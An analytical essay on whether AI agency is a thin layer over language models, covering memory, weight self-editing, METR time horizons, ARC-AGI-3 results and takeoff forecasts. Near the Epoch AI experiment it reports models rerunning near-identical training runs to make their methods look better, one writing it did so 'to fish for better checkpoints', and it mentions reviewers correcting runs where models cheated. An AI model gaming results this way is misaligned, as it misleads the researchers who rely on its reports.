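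This is real learning on the job, and it appeared within a few months without any change to the weights during play. But it may be limited. Epoch AI found that 18 games helped little more than ten, whereas an employee usually keeps improving well beyond the second week. Epoch AI stopped those longer runs in September, though, so they are only weak evidence about the newest models. An outside audit found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, which better training could plausibly fix.

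Deployed agents also rely on compaction, in which the system replaces the record of their work with a summary once it reaches a set length. The best length differs between models. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened much later, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A summary can omit something the agent later needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model search its earlier messages and tool results for details missing from its notes.

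Memory of this kind can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and nearly 100% with a custom one, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The model's weights were the same in both setups. Beam AI, which sells AI agents, attributes the improvement to a harness that keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it can work out a small, unfamiliar world quickly.

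Notes can even help a different model from the one that wrote them. Agno's *Learning machines* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, using notes by GPT-5.6, scored 96.42 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4. But the notes covered the same games, so they may simply have contained the solutions. Byrnes distinguishes between knowing a solution and being better at learning when he criticises studies that claim to teach transformers how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a boss's weak point in a video game can then win in five minutes because they know how to beat that boss, without having become a better learner.

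Elaborate memory software has so far helped less than one might expect. Parth Asawa and colleagues tested several systems on six kinds of work, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports that leaving the record in the model's context window worked better than using dedicated memory products. For jobs that fit in the window, the model's ability to use what it has read seems to matter more than how the scaffold stores it.

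### Putting experience into the weights

Updating a model's weights while it is in use is an old idea. *Dynamic evaluation* traces one version to 2010, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues gave a network an extra training step on each piece of text it had just processed. This improved its predictions and required no new architecture. It is harder to keep updating a model for months without damaging what it has already learned, which methods such as Google Research's *The sleep framework* are meant to do.

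Many recent methods leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W itself. Producing an adapter normally takes many steps of fine-tuning. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and output the adapter almost immediately. In effect, it guesses where fine-tuning would have ended up.

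A commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA as a counterexample to Byrnes, who called it a cool idea but didn't think it was real continual learning. Byrnes seems right so far. Storing a document's contents in the weights is useful, but it differs from working through a difficult subject and forming concepts that make the next one easier. Another commenter asked whether much larger adapters could hold that kind of knowledge. Perhaps they could, but the model would still need a way to work out what to store in them.

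In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself, then let it decide what to change. The model diagnosed a fault and edited the weights responsible, without any gradient-based training. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. Over the first eight sessions in which it submitted an edit, its accuracy only went up. When the researchers gave it a damaged copy of itself, its repair raised the copy's accuracy on image tests from 7% to 70%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. The two-billion-parameter version made no edits, so the ability seems to depend on competence that comes with scale.

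This result is remarkable, but it looks closer to unhobbling than to learning a new subject, because the model fixed faults that were keeping it from using what it already knew. Similarly, a student who realises that they always misread the last line of an exam question will get better marks without knowing any more mathematics.

All these methods start with a pretrained language model and depend on its knowledge, so they are additions to language models rather than a new paradigm. Byrnes expects real continual learning to come from explicit code that changes the weights as the system runs. A language model that fine-tunes itself every night on the day's work would also fit that description, and he accepts that such a loop would count as a continual learning algorithm. But he doesn't think a closed group of language models could use it to invent useful concepts and absorb them. When a commenter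 cited a new system for mathematics as evidence that this might work, Byrnes objected that it relied on the proof checker Lean, which human mathematicians did without for centuries. He otherwise left the question open.

AI companies already run a slow version of the loop. They collect records of how people use a model, train the next one partly on those records, and release it some months later. One commenter suggested that a model could keep what it learns about a job in a very long context until the next training run moves it into the weights. This might be good enough for a business. It would not meet Byrnes's standard, because people still choose the data and fix the mistakes, and he asks what the models could achieve if nobody helped them for a hundred years.

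### Famous proofs and a missed invention

In 2026, language models solved some problems that had defeated experts for generations, which one might not expect if they can't form new concepts. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release. Astra also scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems.

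These results are strong evidence that models trained on human text can get beyond what people already know, but weaker evidence that they can invent new concepts. A proof as long as the Riemann one may consist entirely of familiar steps, though people used to assume that the great open problems would require new theories because human mathematicians usually make progress that way. Byrnes wrote in March that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks. Whether or not that is still true, the proofs since then have made it a less serious limitation.

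Models have done much less well at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

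Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match SDPO, even though their pretraining data apparently described it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models had the concept in their weights, where Byrnes says it needs to be, so something else must have held them back. The earlier models' failure therefore doesn't prove that they couldn't come up with a new concept. Carrying out experiments well seems to have been at least as hard as having the idea.

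The result also weakens the argument that AI research needs little new learning. SDPO is a training technique in an established field, and models already have the concepts needed to devise it. If recombining existing ideas were enough, they should have found this sort of technique. But SDPO is only one invention, and Owen and Bye chose it because it had worked. Most human researchers who set out to beat a strong baseline with the same budget would probably fail too.

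Other searches have gone better. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had models propose ideas, ran the experiments automatically and used the results to guide the next proposals. Within ten rounds, the search found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard RL method, and a recipe that cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Beating a baseline is easier than matching a good recent invention, which may explain most of the difference from Epoch's result. The models tended to run out of ideas early. When the researchers used RL to train a model to propose better ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas didn't, because it settled on simple proposals.

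A method called TTT-Discover updates a model's weights while the model works on a single problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover produced a version of some GPU code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold that was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task described its strategy as similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. By learning from its own attempts, the model became more skilled at using known ideas.

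More open-ended research is harder still. In a July 2026 study, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations and suggests that more targeted training might overcome them.

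Both models also showed poor judgment in Epoch's experiment. They reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Human researchers gain much of their judgment from months spent on failed projects. Developers can try to train that judgment into the next model, but an agent with fixed weights can keep only what it writes down about a failed project.

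## Has agentic ability risen smoothly with language model progress?

Agents have been finishing longer and longer tasks despite their weak judgment on long projects. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold from the spring of 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop and mostly got stuck, whereas coding agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. If agency is a thin layer over pretrained competence, agents should have improved roughly in step with the underlying models. If it is a separate capability, models could have kept getting better at predicting text while agents didn't improve, or agents could have improved sharply for reasons that have little to do with predicting text.

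### How long a task a model can finish

The best long record is METR's series of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it:

1. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from test runs.
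2. METR gives the model a scaffold and has it attempt each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and correct them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In simple form the curve is

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

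A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The task instructions make clear what counts as success, so the horizon mostly measures execution.

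Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months. After METR (2026) revised its tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, it estimated faster recent growth, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. On the revised tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes that November.

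The speed-up since 2024 is less certain than the growth itself. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks, so changing the tasks alone made progress look noticeably faster. The change cut the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Opus 4.5's horizon could plausibly be anywhere from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, worked through the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

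Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain some of the speed-up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of an hour. Over the next nine months, the horizon grew from one hour to five hours and 20 minutes, doubling roughly every 113 days. That is slower than doubling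 every 89 days but still much faster than every seven months. The exact figure is unreliable because it rests on only two models with wide intervals, but the easier range doesn't seem to explain the whole speed-up.

### Beyond 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new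 tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

RL works best where success is quick to check, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. A model's time horizon can therefore keep growing on tasks that a program can check while other parts of agency lag. METR's staff may have set a high bar for tests they would use, and two kinds of task is a small sample. But Epoch AI found a similar weakness when models failed to invent a good training method.

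Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend misleads people about real work as well. He compares horizons that others have extrapolated from models' general capability scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would expect a large gap because, it says, its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and its timings reflect a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A constant gap would mean only that real work is harder than the tests.

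Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continued for a few years, the extrapolated trend would be a poor guide to how agents perform at work. However, four months is a short time, and employees tend to give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

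### How small gains become long tasks

Doubling every few months sounds like an explosion in ability, but fairly ordinary progress can produce it. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it finishes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

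Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the number it finishes four times in five.

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In each row the model makes a tenth as many mistakes as in the row above and gets about ten times as far. When mistakes are rare, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

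Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), then tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and had it look up some of the words at every turn and keep a running total of their numbers. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones could do a single turn perfectly.

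But the mistakes weren't independent. When Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the record of earlier turns, the model made more errors in later ones, as a predictor would if it used its own past output as evidence of who is writing. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before answering removed it. GPT-5, a reasoning model, could carry out more than 1,000 steps. If the result applies beyond sums, training models to reason produced part of the growth in horizons since 2024 by stopping them from imitating their own mistakes.

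Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same mathematics to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of the task, as a person would measure it, so that

p(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord found that agents' success rates fall roughly exponentially as tasks get longer, a curve that fitted the data fairly well. It implies that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon only about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes. An agent left in charge of a company's bank account would need reliability much closer to 99% than to 50%.

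METR's more detailed results don't fit the simplest version of this model. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. If chance slips caused its failures, it should have succeeded about half the time on each task of roughly that length. METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 therefore probably lacked something it needed for many of the tasks it failed, and more care at each step would not have helped. Horizons must have grown partly because models gained abilities they previously lacked, as well as because they became more reliable.

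An agent's horizon also depends on how well it recovers from mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes will get as far as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Ord pointed out that people's success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they are better at catching mistakes. METR's chart therefore doesn't show whether a longer horizon comes from progress in text prediction, because the base model makes fewer mistakes, or from progress in the layer on top, because post-training has taught the agent to check its work.

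### When loss and capability moved separately

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss helps to separate the two. It covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. In Cotra and Denain's fit of two straight lines to the record, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. For a model with a loss of 0.90, a year at the old rate would raise the typical probability it gives to the correct token from 41% to 42%, while a year at the new rate would raise it to 48%. Techkoll reports that METR estimates the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one draws the lines.

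Agents' time horizons grew fastest while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. If loss measured progress toward agents, horizons should have grown slowly until early 2026 and quickly after that.

Epoch AI looked for the cause of the speed-up in a study from April 2026. It took four measures, including its general capability index and METR's time horizons, and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to data from before a cutoff date, then checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for models that write out long reasoning and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

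This is good evidence that something changed in how developers trained or ran their models after pretraining. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the break in its capability index in April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster, and the break in METR's horizons in October, after which they grew 40% faster. Since OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September, either the April estimate is a few months early, which is quite possible with so few models, or something else had already begun to speed up progress. Epoch also warns that the measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

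Since then the index has climbed very evenly. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, the record rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August, 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for most of that period. Individual pairs of models show the same pattern. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes the difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3 largely to RL.

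The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to drop steeply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a break. The METR researchers' suggestion about extra output tokens, from a December 5 note, could also explain this. According to Techkoll, OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they gained from better use of those tokens and how much from better prediction. An index could rise in a nearly straight line throughout if better use of tokens drove it in 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was weak, and pretraining drove it afterward.

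This would explain both halves of the record, but only if the new source arrived just as the old one weakened and contributed about the right amount. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports. Another possibility is that the index missed an acceleration, which can happen when the best models have nearly mastered its tests. METR also finds that strong models are getting harder to measure.

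### Was OpenAI catching up?

The sudden fall in loss may reflect one company's circumstances more than AI progress in general. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A new base model, code-named Spud, arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had plenty of computing power that its earlier pretraining runs hadn't used, so it could follow with one or more larger runs within months. On this account, the chart shows two years of ordinary progress compressed into a few months. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

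OpenAI's own figures give it some support. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much larger model that came out more than a year earlier. So at least the first part of the fall in loss only returned to a level OpenAI had already reached at greater expense. GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model have since reached a much lower loss.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, also fits the catch-up explanation. METR sees a fainter speed-up there in 2026, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company that never paused should have less to catch up on. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Catching up may not be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's curve still bends a little. AI systems now do a good deal of the research at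 both companies, which could also have sped up pretraining.

Ord's more basic worry is that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The choice of code as the test text, at least, is probably not the problem, since Ivanov got much the same results for open-weight models whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

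Individual companies have progressed less evenly than the industry as a whole. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's break in 2024 was really OpenAI's, because OpenAI set most of the records at the time. When one company slows down, another usually sets the next record, so a chart of only the best model at each date doesn't show individual companies' stalls.

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's agents improved enormously, while the base models beneath them barely improved. This doesn't fit a very simple thin-layer view, in which better prediction drives all the progress. It also doesn't fit a view in which agency has a separate origin, because the agents improved through more training and better use of the same language models.

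### Games without instructions

Both the capability indexes and METR's horizons rely mostly on tasks that come with instructions. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests agents on small turn-based games without telling them what to do. According to ARC Prize, to do well an agent must explore, form a model that predicts what its actions will do, work out what state it should be trying to reach, and plan a way there, correcting itself as it learns more. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. It scores models on whether they finish and how few actions they need.

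From March to May 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Then the scores rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* also gives scores for ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the model infers a rule from a few examples of a grid puzzle, with nothing to explore:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, static puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
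| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Scores on the static puzzles would have been almost useless for predicting scores on the games, because a model can be very good at abstract puzzles and have little of whatever ability the games test. GPT-5.6 was nearly as good as GPT-6 at the puzzles but scored less than a tenth as much on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, came within about two points of Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but was 70 points behind it on the games. Many other small or open-weight models also scored near the bottom on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%.

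The table overstates the jump, however, because the list gives one score per model without naming the harness, and the harness matters a great deal here. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but between turns the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for managing long contexts. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

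| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6's 99.95% in the longer list evidently comes from the Provider Adapter. The July scores are probably from the Standard harness, since ARC Prize announced only with the Astra results that it would report both from then on. If so, the fair comparison is between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large jump in less than two months. The size of the jump also depends on how much the model reasons, because at low effort Astra scored less than Opus 5 had in July. A better harness may also explain some of Sonnet 5.5's lead over Inkling 2 Small, though probably not all of it.

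The second column also shows that once Astra could keep its own reasoning, how hard it thought at each turn made little difference. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter. Its main difficulty in the Standard harness seems to have been rebuilding its understanding from notes at every turn. This is one of the clearest cases of unhobbling, since an ordinary program raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort with no change to the model. Other language models might not show the same ability if given a better memory. OpenAI may well have trained Astra to work with its reasoning preserved, in which case the Standard harness took away something the model had learned to depend on.

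ARC Prize's recordings suggest that Astra worked the games out. Its notes used a shorthand it made up for each game, with coordinates for the controls and ordered lists of moves. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding a path, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This behavior is much closer to LeCun's picture of an agent that plans with a model of its world than to a system repeating familiar text, although Astra built its model from notes and code rather than video.

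### A jump in scores and a jump in ability

A score can rise suddenly even if the abilities behind it improve gradually. Suppose that success at a game requires all four of ARC Prize's components, and that a model manages each one half the time, independently. It will succeed in about 6% of games, because 0.5⁴ is 0.0625. If it manages each one 90% of the time, it will succeed in 66%. Those figures are close to the Standard scores of GPT-5.6 and Astra, though the success rate on each component has less than doubled. Nobody has measured the components separately, so this shows only that gradual improvement could have produced the jump. Scoring by the number of actions would make the jump steeper, since a model that takes more actions to solve a game gets less credit.

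ARC Prize's observations, however, suggest that understanding a particular game may be close to all or nothing, even if the number of games a model understands grows gradually. Before the release, its researchers expected AI to solve games eventually but to need many more actions than people. Instead, frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

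Targeted training is another possible cause of the jump. The games that ARC Prize scores here are private, so models can't have memorised them, but OpenAI and its competitors had several months to train on similar games. If they did, the jump would show how quickly RL can add a skill that developers target, and would be weaker evidence of a general ability to explore. Scores on a different kind of unfamiliar task would help distinguish between these explanations, and the available ones are less impressive. On the board game Earthborne Rangers, the same generation of models has only recently begun to improve with practice.

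The games in ARC Prize's benchmark leave out much of what makes exploration hard. Their rules never change and involve no chance, and each game has a definite goal that its designers built in for the agent to find. The agent doesn't have to be patient with other people or risk anyone's money. On November 17, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra with a perfect score. At the end of that month, the same model ran five real businesses for Andon Labs and sold nothing. ARC Prize has maintained from the start that mastering the benchmark would not amount to human-level AI.

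People who think agency is a thin layer can fairly point out that all of these models are language models. No other design produced the jump, and it came in the same months that OpenAI's loss was falling fastest. Pachocki could argue that better pretraining supplied the understanding and a modest harness let the model use it. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI surely changed its post-training between the two models as well, and the public data don't show how much pretraining and post-training each contributed.

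Those who doubt that agentic ability has risen smoothly can argue that the usual measures gave no warning. GPT-5.6 was an excellent language model with a nearly perfect score on static puzzles, but it could barely explore a simple game. No one could have predicted from its loss or its place on the capability indexes that a model two months later would explore one better than most people. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky was talking about language models in general, but ARC-AGI-3 is a very good example. A measure that can't be used to predict when an ability will arrive is much less useful than its smooth curve suggests, even if the ability eventually arrives.

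The games challenge Byrnes's view in particular. A game with unknown controls and no instructions is a small version of his unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, and Astra plays such games better than the median person. He can reply that the games are too short to require the kind of learning he cares about most, in which a person builds new ideas on top of one another for weeks. That reply is reasonable, but he would be conceding that models can figure things out over shorter periods, which in 2025 still seemed to be a clear difference between language models and people.

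## What each answer implies about the speed of takeoff

The speed of takeoff depends not only on whether agency is a thin layer or a separate capability, but also on when developers add it to models and whether they add it all at once. People usually infer that agents will improve as smoothly as language models have if agency is a thin layer, and that capable agents will arrive abruptly if it is a separate capability. But developers might find a simple addition only after years of progress in the underlying models, and agents would then improve all at once. They might also build a difficult capability gradually, in public, over a decade.

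| | Early, or in stages | Late, or all at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency is cheap to add** | Agents improve along with language models | Agents jump to the level that models already support |
| **Agency is hard to build** | Agents improve gradually, on a schedule of their own | A new kind of AI goes from obscure to superhuman within two years |

### A cheap addition, early or late

If developers add agency about as soon as each model can support it, little unused ability builds up, so agents improve along with models. Progress can still be fast, because model improvement can itself speed up, as OpenAI's pretraining did in 2026. But anyone who follows the models will have a fair idea of what agents will soon be able to do.

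If the addition comes late, there is an overhang, meaning ability that goes unused until someone supplies a missing piece. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that holding back language model agents could create one. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agent design turned out to matter, a small later investment would quickly improve AI a great deal.

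Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would be gone. He thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also thought a day was worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. On those numbers, the day lost early and the half day gained later are worth about the same, and he was ambivalent about the speedup.

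An overhang also limits how far agents can jump, because once someone supplies the missing piece, agents rise to roughly what the underlying model's competence allows and then improve at the model's pace again. The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may be a small example. Developers have invested heavily in agents since 2023, so the overhang is probably smaller than Christiano feared. The most obvious piece still missing is learning that lasts, and adding it would cause a larger jump as models improve. A memory system that let GPT-4 learn a job over several months might have produced a passable assistant, but today the same system would be added to models that help prove famous theorems.

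### A hard capability that comes in stages

Dwarkesh Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compares it to learning from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that AI companies would release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also doubts that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead, because its rivals would try the feature, work out how it was done and copy it. He concedes that if a complete solution appeared suddenly, the company that had it would win outright.

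The board game results from 2026 fit his view fairly well, because models began to learn from practice but gained little after about ten games.

But a capability can require a great deal of work, arrive in stages and still arrive quickly, if AIs do the work. This is how takeoff happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long each stage would take if only humans did the research and computing power stayed fixed:

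| From | To | Human-only research time (median) | Speed-up from AI at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250× |

The middle stage would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up, but the speed-up grows to 250-fold by the end, so the simulation puts it at about four months. All three stages together take about a year. These estimates are very rough. The authors say they relied heavily on intuition, and their 80% interval for the last stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this model in December 2025 and puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later.

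Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a simple formula for this:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving further

*AI 2027* predicts a fast takeoff because, although the difficulty rises steeply, the effort rises even faster. Steven Byrnes also expects a fast takeoff, but because he thinks the difficulty will be low.

### Thirty person-years and a gaming GPU

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By contrast, he says, *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the step to take at most two years of calendar time, and it might happen within a single training run. He also guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

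That contrast is about right if one counts AIs' work. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as a system that a company can run with 30 agents for every human researcher, each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A company with 1,000 researchers would then get 900,000 person-years of coding in a year, and later systems would do more. The human-only estimates are smaller, adding up to 118 years, or 118,000 person-years for the same 1,000 people, but that is still about 4,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

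His low research estimate depends on the simple core of intelligence that he thinks the brain has, and on three further premises:

- A learner that doesn't imitate people has no easy early stage. Anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from doing useful work that language models can't do, so by the time it is useful, the obstacles are behind it.
- There is a lot of room above the human level. Developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies learn.
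- No slow bottleneck remains. Once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details.

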